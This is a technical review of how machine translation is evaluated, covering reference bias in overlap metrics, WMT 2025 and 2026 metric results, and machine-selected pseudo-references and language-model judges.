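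Human translations also score higher on a measure based on grammar alone. In Griebel and Underwood's study of translated novels, the part-of-speech classifier judged 27.5% of human-translated paragraphs more likely to be original English than translated, compared with 21.4% for Google Translate and 15.3% for TranslateGemma, a small translation model. The original English novels in the classifier's training data date from 1800 to 1930, so the human score may partly reflect the period style of older translations.

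The small negative correlation that Griebel and Underwood found between fluency and CometKiwi's faithfulness score also varies by translator. After they controlled for paragraph length, the correlation was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and close to zero for TranslateGemma. The idiom test supports the suspicion that CometKiwi's preference for literal text explains part of the correlation, because Griebel and Underwood used the 2022 version, which scored literal translations of idioms higher in all nine languages. However, the idioms were translated from English into other languages, while the novels were translated into English.

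Language models are trained on enormous amounts of original writing before they learn to translate, so it is odd that they translate literally. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the habit comes from the later stage of training, when models learn from example translations. Three expert translators marked the unnatural stretches in documents translated by five language models, including GPT-4. On average, more than a fifth of the text was marked in 45% of the English–Chinese documents and 51% of the German–English ones. Asking GPT-4 for natural wording in the translation prompt did not help consistently, but asking it to polish its finished translations cut its share of such documents from 43% to 25%, so it could write more naturally than it did when translating.

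The experts then examined 1,000 examples from a widely used training set and found the same fault in 40% of the English–Chinese ones and 34% of the German–English ones. Most of that set is old WMT test data, the same kind of text that Facebook's team used for fine-tuning in 2019, so literal references can shape a system before anyone evaluates it.

To test this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the training references and trained two small models on the result. The experts assessed one of these models and ranked its output well ahead of that of a version trained on the original references, with an average rank of 1.4 against 2.3 out of three for English–Chinese and 1.7 against 2.3 for German–English. Training on GPT-4's direct translations gave little or no improvement in naturalness, which suggests that the polishing made the difference. To check accuracy without relying on literal references,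 the team used the 2022 CometKiwi metric, on which the new output scored slightly higher than the old. Since that metric tends to favour literal wording, at least for idioms, the real gain may be larger.

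## Overlap metrics return to the top: the WMT 2025 evaluation task

On the slang, idioms and verse of the MENT benchmark, BLEU with a natural reference did better than learned metrics that used no reference. WMT's 2025 competition for evaluation methods found something similar on news, social media, speech and fiction, and is the strongest recent evidence in favour of references. chrF, an overlap metric from 2015, agreed with raters on single passages better than the language models and newly trained metrics did, and only YiSi-1, an embedding-based metric from 2019, beat it.

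### The test and its two measures

The competition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 pairs, while English–Italian and English–Maasai had none. The organisers made the texts harder than in earlier years. For news, speech and social media, they used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the documents it rated most difficult. The passages averaged about 100 words. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), raters gave each system 326 to 450 scores in most pairs. With two scores per passage, that makes roughly 160 to 225 passages, compared with 1,997 sentences in the 2019 English–German test.

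Lavie and colleagues measured agreement with the raters in two ways. Soft pairwise accuracy tests how well a metric ranks whole systems:

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

For each pair, p_h is the p-value of a test of whether the raters scored the first system higher than the second, and p_m is the p-value of the same test on the metric's scores. A value near 0 means the first system scored clearly higher, and a value near 1 means the second did. If the raters clearly prefer the first system (p_h = 0.01) and the metric ranks the second clearly higher (p_m = 0.98), the pair scores 0.03. If the raters barely separate the two (p_h = 0.45) and the metric barely reverses their order (p_m = 0.55), the pair scores 0.90, whereas ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0.

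The other measure is for single passages. For every pair of translations of the same passage, the rater's verdict is that the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the metric gives the same verdict. Metrics seldom give two translations exactly the same score, so the procedure treats small differences as ties and sets each metric's cut-off at the value that gives the best accuracy. A metric that gives every translation of a passage the same score is still right on every tie. The organisers included a control that does this, using only the source, and it reaches an accuracy of 0.193.

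### The results

The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with references. GEMBA-v2 prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for a rating, and TASER prompts OpenAI's o3.

| Scorer | Uses reference | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
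| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three ranks for single passages. Their lead is small, since YiSi-1 was right on about 19 more pairs per thousand than COMET-22. Language models led at ranking whole systems, without using any reference.

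GPT-4.1 is probably much better at judging systems than at judging passages because its scores are coarse. The prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and described only four points on the scale, so two good translations of one passage will often get the same score. Averaging over many passages recovers the difference between the systems.

Lavie's team had not expected such simple metrics to do so well. They suggested that harder texts, longer passages, fewer passages and a wider range of languages might explain the result. They ran several checks themselves and asked other researchers to investigate.

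The first concerned the measure, soft pairwise accuracy, which averages passage scores to get a system's score, whereas chrF and BLEU pool their counts over the whole test set. With ordinary pairwise accuracy, which needs no such averaging, chrF fell only from 0.789 to 0.783 and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849, so the measure does not explain the result.

### Systems tuned to raise a metric

Another check concerned systems whose scores on a metric may be inflated because they used it in training or to choose among candidate translations. Kocmi and colleagues report that eleven teams selected the candidate that agreed best with the others, and nine mentioned using quality estimation. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but raters placed it considerably lower.

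Lavie's team repeated the ranking using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF stayed almost level (0.789 to 0.786). Tuning therefore accounts for about four fifths of COMET-22's deficit against chrF. This reflects a weakness of learned metrics when systems are tuned to them rather than a strength of overlap metrics, which few developers now use as a training target.

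WMT's selection of systems for human evaluation may have added to the deficit. There were too many entries to rate, so the organisers combined the scores of MetricX-24, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, and mostly kept the systems that scored best. Systems that these metrics overrated were more likely to reach the raters than systems they underrated, so the test contains more of the metrics' mistakes than a random sample of systems would. chrF was used in the selection only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where a variant of it replaced the other metrics. This effect is an inference from the procedure, and neither team measured it.

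### The same metric with and without a reference

Two teams entered their method both with and without a reference, which comes close to a direct test of what a reference adds. The next table gives soft pairwise accuracy for these methods, first over all systems and then over those unlikely to have used a metric. COMET-22 and CometKiwi are separate models with the same training data, so comparing them is a less direct test.

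| Method | All systems, with reference | All systems, without | Untuned systems, with reference | Untuned systems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| COMET-22 / CometKiwi | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.770 | 0.551 |

Access to the reference improved MetricX-25 by 0.046 over all systems, but by almost nothing once the tuned systems were excluded. This may be because developers can train a system towards a reference-free score, which needs only the source, but not towards a reference that nobody has published yet. If so, the reference helped MetricX-25 mainly by making it harder to exploit. The gap between the two COMET metrics, however, grew from 0.183 to 0.219 when the tuned systems were excluded. Some of that gap comes from differences between the models. On Italian and Maasai, an entry whose scores elsewhere match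 COMET-22's almost exactly ranked systems better than CometKiwi (0.605 against 0.517), and neither had a reference for those languages.

The reference seemed to help TASER more on single passages, where its accuracy was 0.549 with references and 0.499 without, but it probably accounts for much less than that 0.050 difference. The entry that normally used references also scored Italian and Maasai, which had none, and was still more accurate there than the reference-free entry, at 0.528 to 0.493. The two entries must therefore differ in something else. For MetricX-25, the reference raised accuracy on single passages by 0.015.

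Kim and colleagues treat reference-free metrics as a baseline that any metric with a reference should beat. In 2025 each metric beat its own reference-free version, but chrF, which has no model of meaning, also beat most reference-free methods on single passages.

### Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri

Much of the lead on single passages comes from two language pairs in which systems often wrote the wrong kind of text. Many produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India. The table separates these two pairs from the other twelve, whose averages come from the organisers' results for each pair.

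| Scorer | All 14 | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.595 | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.625 | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.534 |
| TASER, with reference | 0.549 | 0.432 | 0.651 | 0.550 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.560 | 0.551 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.538 |
| GEMBA-v2, no reference | 0.533 | 0.370 | 0.593 | 0.542 |
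| Source-only control | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.141 | 0.182 |

For Egyptian Arabic, MetricX-25 with a reference was exactly as accurate as the control that does not use the translation. It had learned to compare meanings, and a translation into Modern Standard Arabic can have the right meaning despite being in the wrong dialect. chrF compares spellings and word forms, so it gave higher scores to the output in the right dialect. The sensitivity to wording that causes reference bias was an advantage here because the error was in the choice of dialect.

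In the other twelve pairs, MetricX-25 and TASER with references outperform YiSi-1, and GEMBA-v2, which uses no reference, is level with chrF. Excluding pairs after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking, but Lavie's team independently named the excluded pairs, along with English–Serbian, as the ones where systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. Excluding English–Serbian as well does not change the order of the metrics in the table.

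The organisers' main results use the first of two sets of ratings, because the second arrived too late. The second set supports the same reading. Over the 12 language pairs it covers, YiSi-1 (0.570), chrF (0.568) and BERTScore (0.565) lead COMET-22 (0.552) and MetricX-25 with a reference (0.551). Without Arabic and Bhojpuri, MetricX-25 leads with 0.570, followed by TASER with 0.565 and YiSi-1 with 0.558.

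A separate test from the same competition, covering 11 African language pairs, also points to low-resource languages. On these pairs, chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric entered. Both did poorly, and most methods had correlations with the raters below 0.4. Unlike chrF, trained metrics learn from human ratings, and their training data includes few for such languages.

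### Good and poor references

Raters scored the references alongside the machine translations, so the organisers could compare language pairs with good and poor references. The reference ranked alone at the top in five pairs: English into Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese. In three others it ranked in the middle, at 9–11 of 19 for English–Russian, 11–13 of 19 for English–Chinese and 9–12 of 21 for Czech–German.

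Soft pairwise accuracy fell from the good group to the poor group by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU, 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. It rose for several reference-free scorers, by as much as 0.201 for Command R7B, a small language model.

Lavie's team expected reference-free scorers to improve, but the references cannot have caused the improvement because those scorers never saw them, so the groups must differ in other ways. Command R7B's weakest result was on Egyptian Arabic (0.171), which belongs to the good group. Given the differences between the groups, the drop for overlap metrics is more telling, because they got worse on languages that were easier for small models.

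The drop comes entirely from Russian and Chinese, where chrF scored 0.542 and 0.658, compared with 0.816 and 0.798 for GPT-4.1. On Czech–German, chrF reached 0.896, its best result for any pair, even though the reference was only mediocre.

Three pairs is a small sample, but Kocmi and colleagues published the reference's rank group for 13. In the six pairs where the reference was in the top group, chrF averaged 0.851 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.869. In the other seven, chrF fell to 0.727 and GPT-4.1 only to 0.843. An overlap metric evidently depends on a reference at least as good as the best systems, and fewer than half of these 13 references met that standard.

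These figures show how sensitive chrF is to a reference's quality, but not how much it favours literal output, because a poor reference is not necessarily literal and nobody measured the word order of the 2025 references.

### Texts selected with chrF

Raters saw only half of the test passages. To focus the raters on passages where systems differed, the organisers computed chrF between every pair of outputs for each passage and kept the passages with the lowest average similarity. Using chrF to select passages could favour chrF in the results, though this is an inference that neither Lavie's team nor Kocmi's team raises.

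When all outputs for a passage are nearly identical, their chrF scores differ only slightly, and those differences are mostly noise. Dropping such passages therefore removes many of the hardest cases for chrF. Passages where one system wrote in the wrong language or broke down remain, because that output shares few characters with the others, and these failures are easy to detect with chrF.

The selection could also work against chrF. Outputs can differ on the surface because several systems found different good translations, and an overlap metric handles those cases worst. Passages with real differences in quality also help other metrics. The selection never used the reference, so it affects a reference-based score only indirectly. Rating a random sample of the discarded passages would show whether chrF does worse on them. The African test came from a separate data set, so the selection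 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Reference bias among the best systems

A metric can agree well with human judgements over all systems and still misrank the best ones, as BLEU did in the 2019 English–German test. Literal references may have caused such errors in 2025 too. With 20 systems, a metric could reverse every pair among the best five, order every other pair correctly and still have an accuracy of 0.95, and no metric in 2025 did better than 0.85.

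Lavie's team did not report results for the leading systems alone, but some of their figures fit this reading. In the three pairs where systems often used the wrong language, dialect or script, quality varied greatly, and chrF and GPT-4.1 ranked systems equally well, at 0.84. In the other eleven pairs, chrF averaged 0.774 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.851. This comparison does not isolate the top systems, and reference quality also varies across the pairs. A direct test would recompute the results for the five or six systems that raters placed highest in each pair. Anyone could run it, because the organisers have released the scores and code.

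They also calculated that a BLEU lead of 3.0 points gives 80% confidence that raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. For chrF, the figure is 2.8. These thresholds allow for noise but not for systematic bias. In the 2019 three-system test, the plain system led the post-edited one by 4.8 BLEU points, so a developer applying the 3.0 threshold would have trusted a ranking that raters reversed.

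Overlap metrics can still penalise good output when the reference has a different style. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested language models that were given instructions to tailor a translation to its audience and purpose. The instructions raised scores from language-model judges but lowered chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, by 3.7 to 11.1 points across five languages. xCOMET fell by 0.014 to 0.049. The judges and xCOMET disagreed on 21% to 50% of cases in conversation and social media, compared with about 10% in formal text. The paper suggests reference bias as the cause, since the references were rather formal. Without human ratings, however, the judges may instead have been too generous to output that followed instructions.

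The 2025 result has already changed how researchers describe chrF. Kim and colleagues include it because it is still widely used, though they consider it superseded on the 2024 task. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) includes it as one of the strongest metrics of 2025. That description holds for a test with systems of very uneven quality and references that translators wrote from scratch. It may not hold for 2026, when WMT planned to use references that were either post-edited or generated and selected by machine.

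## References at WMT 2026: post-edited, machine-selected or absent

Human raters decide WMT's official ranking by judging translations against the source, so the style of a reference cannot affect it. But developers keep scoring new systems against the published references for years, and researchers use them to test metrics. The organisers changed how they obtain these references for 2026, with some translators now correcting machine output instead of translating from the source. For ten language pairs, no person wrote or corrected a reference.

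### What translators are told

The instructions to translators partly determine how literal a reference is. In 2019 WMT asked its agencies to stay as close to the source as fluency allowed. Maja Popović's *On Reducing Translation Shifts in Translations Intended for MT Evaluation*, published the same year, gave a reason for such an instruction. Translators often depart from the structure of the source to suit the conventions of the target language, even where a closer version would be correct. When a reference contains one of these optional shifts, an overlap metric lowers the score of correct output that stayed closer to the source, just as it would for an error. Popović wanted people who translate for test sets to make fewer shifts.

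Freitag's team started from the same weakness in the metrics and recommended the opposite, references that depart from the source as much as possible. Against a reference with few shifts, an accurate literal system gets full credit and a more natural one is marked down. A paraphrased reference removes the literal system's advantage but sometimes lowers the scores of correct translations. In Zouhar and Bojar's Czech study, an accurate translation that followed the English order lost most of its BLEU score when compared with a free reference, which is the loss that worried Popović. The case for references with few shifts was stronger when nearly all systems translated literally, and it weakens as they learn to restructure sentences.

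Both proposals assume that the translator starts from the source text. In its briefs in the early 2020s, WMT required this and warned that post-editing machine output would bias the evaluation. In its plan for the 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) instead announced an updated brief that encouraged post-editing, and added that "many language pairs will not have human reference at all".

### Reasons for the change

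The organisers gave no reason for either decision in the plan, but cost is a likely one. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes human references as expensive, slow to produce and hard to scale as the number of language pairs grows. Five of the paper's six authors help organise WMT's evaluation task. The translation task listed 23 language pairs in 2026, while the 2025 evaluation task covered 16.

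The ten pairs without any human reference are English into Armenian, Belarusian, Indonesian, Kazakh, Korean, Russian, Thai, Ukrainian, and Chinese in both simplified and traditional script. Russian and simplified Chinese are two of the three languages whose human references ranked only in the middle of the field in 2025. For these ten pairs, Kanojia's team supplied pseudo-references, which are machine translations selected by software. For Czech–Ukrainian, WMT gave entrants in the evaluation task no reference at all. It also took the pair off its list of eight priorities because it expected that some metrics could not score the pair. BLEU and chrF, for instance, need a reference to score a translation.

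WMT (2026) used only one type of reference per language pair. Comparing metric results for post-edited and machine-selected references therefore also means comparing languages, unless the same texts have a second set of references. Kanojia's team built such a set for six pairs that had human translations.

WMT also stopped using metrics to decide which systems people rate. In 2025 the organisers had dropped entries with low automatic scores. For 2026 they planned to have people rate every system except broken ones, with a sampling procedure that, according to WMT, selects weaker systems less and less often. They dropped the preliminary automatic ranking too. Kocmi and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this ranking might be biased, but the organisers did not cite the warning as their reason.

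### Is the human reference still the best translation?

Post-editing machine output makes sense if that output is now better than a translator's first version. Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of this in WMT's MQM campaigns, where annotators rate the human reference alongside the systems. The table gives the reference's rank and the share of its segments in which annotators marked at least one error. Two English–German campaigns included two references.

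| Year | Language pair | Rank of the reference | Segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
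| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference ranked first in five of the six campaigns of 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. Kim's team conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. The clearest support is the English–Spanish row, where the reference had the smallest share of faulty segments in the table and still came eighth. It lost because several systems were very good, not because the translator was careless.

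The trend is less certain. Only English–German appears in all three years, so the fall in 2024 partly reflects a change of languages. Error shares are also hard to compare because raters and guidelines changed between campaigns. In 2022, three annotators read each English–Chinese segment, so each had three chances to be marked with an error.

Later ratings point the other way. In 2025, raters using ESA placed the human reference alone at the top in five language pairs. For 2026, Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the averages from WMT's released ratings for 16 pairs and 44 systems, counting the human translations as systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first. Post-edited translations came eighth when every segment counted equally, and second when every document did. These positions are rough because human translations exist for only six of the 16 pairs.

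Spoken material explains much of the jump from eighth to second. Raters scored each spoken transcript as one segment, while a software document could have as many as 37, so averaging by document gives speech far more weight. People also beat machines by the widest margin on speech, partly because the human translators had a better source text. WMT explains that the human references follow a corrected transcript. The systems could use the video, but they received a raw automatic transcript, which could contain recognition errors.

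Judging by the raters' error counts, neither post-editing nor translating from scratch was clearly better. They marked fewer errors per segment in post-edited translations (0.81) than in translations from scratch (1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). The two sets cover different segments, so small differences between them mean little.

### How software selected a reference

Kanojia's team built pseudo-references for 3,277 documents in four steps:

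1. Seven models translated the documents. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models did so under four or five set-ups each. The simplest contained only WMT's own instruction for the document. Others also asked the model to analyse the source first, showed it five sample translations, or added a written description of the accompanying video or screenshot. Two specialised translation models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT, ran once each with a short standard prompt. This made 26 configurations and 80,063 candidate translations.
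2. Three quality estimation models, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL, scored every candidate without a reference.
3. A program discarded candidates that had damaged the HTML or JSON structure of the document and picked one of the rest.
4. GPT-5.5 corrected the selected translation where its score was poor.

In the first version of the third step, the program kept the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. The team then ran a language identifier, which labelled 154 of the selected candidates as being in the wrong language. Each language had 198 documents, and the selected candidate was in another language for 54 of the Kazakh documents (mostly Russian), 63 of the Belarusian (mostly Ukrainian) and 14 of the Armenian (mostly Russian). Nine of the 154 were false alarms in which the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay.

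The scores probably allowed this because a fluent sentence in the wrong language can still have the right meaning, which is also why MetricX accepted Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic in 2025.

Two obvious remedies did not solve the problem. The team tried choosing the candidate that agreed best with other leading candidates, but this still left 87 documents in the wrong language. When several models write in Russian, their outputs agree with one another. The team also asked GPT-5.5 to post-edit every winner with as few changes as possible. That left 19 flagged documents, 18 of them the Indonesian false alarms, but GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents when fewer than 5% had the fault.

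### The penalty for the wrong language

The final selector uses MetricX-24 alone, with a deduction for the wrong language. For each candidate c it calculates

F(c) = (x(c) − μ)/σ − 3 × p(c)

Here x is the MetricX score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x over all the candidates for that document. The last term applies only if the identifier assigns c to the wrong language, and p is the identifier's confidence, from 0 to 1.

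One document was a transcript of old film dialogue that begins "Hello? Yes, Lois." WMT asked for a Kazakh translation, but the best candidate on all three metrics was in Russian. Its MetricX error score was 1.65, against 2.58 for the best Kazakh candidate. With μ = −8.42 and σ = 8.21, the Russian text gets (−1.65 + 8.42)/8.21 = 0.82 and the Kazakh text gets (−2.58 + 8.42)/8.21 = 0.71. The language identifier classified the Russian text as Russian with full confidence, so its score drops to 0.82 − 3 = −2.18 and the Kazakh text wins.

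With the penalty, the identifier found no wrong-language documents among the 3,277, compared with 162 for the same selector without it. The penalty worsened the average score on MetricX, the measure that the selector optimises, by only about 0.05 points. The count of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because the same identifier imposes the penalty and checks the result. The identifier also confused Indonesian with Malay, which pushed some correct Indonesian candidates down the list.

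When several candidates scored almost equally, the program selected the one with the fewest critical errors according to xCOMET. TranslateGemma produced 809 of the references, GPT-5.5 764, Gemini 673, HY-MT 559 and the other three models 443. GPT-5.5 had corrected the remaining 29.

### What raters thought of the selected translations

The team entered its selected translations in the translation task, so WMT's raters scored them like any other entry. They rated 2,292 of the documents. The table groups these by the model that produced the selected translation. The last column gives the average MetricX-24 error score for all of that model's candidates on the rated documents, where lower is better.

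| Producer | Documents | Raters' score (0–100) | MetricX-24 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 80.9 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
| Aya | 89 | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 62.6 | 13.03 |
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| HY-MT | 377 | 52.8 | 5.40 |

TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score, but raters placed its selected translations second to last. On segments where the program had kept a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation, the reference scored within about two points of the six strongest systems in the competition. On segments where it had kept an open model's translation, the reference scored 14 to 17 points below them. Gemini's entry scored nearly the same on both groups of segments (82.8 and 82.5), so harder documents cannot explain the gap.

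A flaw in the set-up may explain part of the failure. The prompt for TranslateGemma and HY-MT named little more than the language and left out WMT's instructions on style and format, but raters saw those instructions and counted a failure to follow them as an error. The two models also lacked the descriptions of the videos, against which raters judged the spoken documents, and open-model references trailed the leaders by about 24 points on speech. MetricX did not receive the instructions or the videos either, so it could not have penalised these faults. Kanojia's team do not test this explanation, but they raise another possibility, that developers had tuned some of the candidate systems on the same family of metrics later used to select among them.

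The team had chosen MetricX by testing all three metrics on WMT's 2025 ratings. Among translations that raters had judged best, its correlation with the ratings was 0.50, against 0.07 for CometKiwi and 0.17 for xCOMET. On the team's own 2026 references, MetricX's correlation with the ratings was only 0.07 for documents without video or images. The 2025 and 2026 figures for MetricX come from different sets of texts, but together they show how poorly a metric can separate translations that are all fairly good, which is what a selector has to do.

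### Do selected references rank systems correctly?

A flawed reference may still produce the right ranking of systems. To test this, Kanojia's team ranked the competing systems by chrF and compared the result with the raters' ranking. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, they could score 30 systems against either reference. Kendall's τ with the raters' ranking was 0.83 using the selected reference and 0.82 using the human one, a difference of about two of the 435 system pairs, ignoring ties. Raters had scored the human translations 5.7 points higher on the same segments, but using them as references did not improve agreement with the raters' ranking. This fits the earlier evidence that quality matters much less once a reference is reasonably accurate.

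The result covers one metric and only language pairs with human translations. Over all 16 pairs, with 38 systems, τ was 0.63, but ten of the pairs have no human reference, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the references and how much from pooling different languages. WMT also included weak systems in the 2026 human evaluation, which tends to raise τ.

Scoring against the selected references also misranked at least one of the stronger systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any entry against these references, 64.0, although raters placed it eighth. It had also written 23% of the references, so its output could hardly avoid resembling some of them.

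### Closeness to one system, and closeness to the source

Post-editing creates a similar advantage for whichever system the translator corrected. The Harlem headline shows how large it can be. Suppose a translator fixes the one weak spot in the literal output "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, während Kirchen in Harlem kämpfen" by changing *kämpfen* to *ums Überleben kämpfen*, "struggle for survival", and the corrected sentence becomes the reference. The table gives BLEU scores for three outputs against this reference, prepared as before.

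| Output | Shares of matching 1- to 4-grams | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uncorrected output itself | 13/13, 11/12, 9/11, 8/10 | 0.857 | 75.5 |
| Another literal output, ending "da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben" | 11/14, 8/13, 6/12, 4/11 | 0.931 | 50.7 |
| The linguist's natural paraphrase | 9/13, 4/12, 3/11, 2/10 | 0.857 | 28.7 |

The only output that needed correcting scores highest, 25 points ahead of the other literal output, which has no faults and loses those points only because it came from a different system. The natural paraphrase scores another 22 points lower because of its structure. It therefore trails the faulty output by 47 points, compared with 23 when the reference was written from scratch by a person. An example of one short sentence exaggerates the effect, and a translator who rewrites heavily would reduce it.

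Post-edited text can also be more literal than a translation from scratch, whichever system produced the draft. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared the two in three data sets covering five translation directions and found that the post-edited translations were simpler and more conventional, and showed more interference from the source language. The cause may be the same as in Freitag's first paraphrasing trial, where linguists left correct sentences almost unchanged.

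Machine output was probably more literal in 2019 than it is now. In the 2026 study by Marmonier's group, the best language model's first drafts were nearly as free as human ones, so a reference made by editing that model's work might lose little naturalness. A reference made by editing an older translation model's output would lose more. How much literalness post-editing adds therefore depends on which system the translator started from.

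The evidence on whether selected references are literal is indirect and mixed. The final selector relied on MetricX-24, which scored idiomatic translations higher than literal ones in the idiom test. The team had first used CometKiwi XL, which mostly scored literal ones higher. But the selector chose translations by TranslateGemma most often, and that model's versions of novels looked the most translated in Griebel and Underwood's study.

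Kanojia's team recorded which model produced each reference, so a researcher can leave out GPT-5.5's references when scoring GPT-5.5. The team did not measure literalness. A researcher could calculate the alignment distance used in Freitag's 2020 study for each model's references, which would show whether some follow the source more closely than others.

### Metrics on the 2026 test

The changes also affect how well metrics agree with raters. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints results from the organisers' 2026 findings on automatic evaluation for the eight priority language pairs. For single passages, the measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation between the gap in metric scores and the gap in ratings, taken over pairs of translations that a rater saw on the same screen. For whole systems, it is again soft pairwise accuracy. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word fragments.

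| Scorer | Uses reference | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

In 2025, language models scoring without a reference were best at ranking whole systems, but chrF beat them on single passages. In 2026 they lead on both, by a wide margin on passages. The main cause is probably newer models. The new passage measure may also help them, since the 2025 measure probably penalised their coarse scores. chrF is still level with COMET-22 on passages and ahead of it on systems.

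System scores rose for chrF, COMET-22 and CometKiwi, probably because the organisers no longer dropped weak entries, which are easy to rank. chrF's 0.890 is therefore not evidence that the new references are better than the old ones. The eight pairs also mix reference types, since English–Indonesian had only a selected reference while Czech–German had human translations too. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the findings paper's subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so a judge of this kind need not be a large proprietary model.

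A language model that judges translations without a reference isn't tied to one translator's wording, but it may favour its own. Tencent's team scored translation systems with TransRubric, in which a language model lists a translation's errors and then scores it. On WMT's 2026 ratings, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric did slightly better on passages than a plain prompt to the same model (0.744 against 0.736). The team used two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, for its own comparison of systems, so the WMT test does not cover the scores the team reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its slower reasoning mode, came first in that comparison with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. The same translations came fourth when an OpenAI model judged them with a different prompt. The gaps in that second ranking are under a point, and DeepSeek's translations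 may simply be good, but no human rated them to check.
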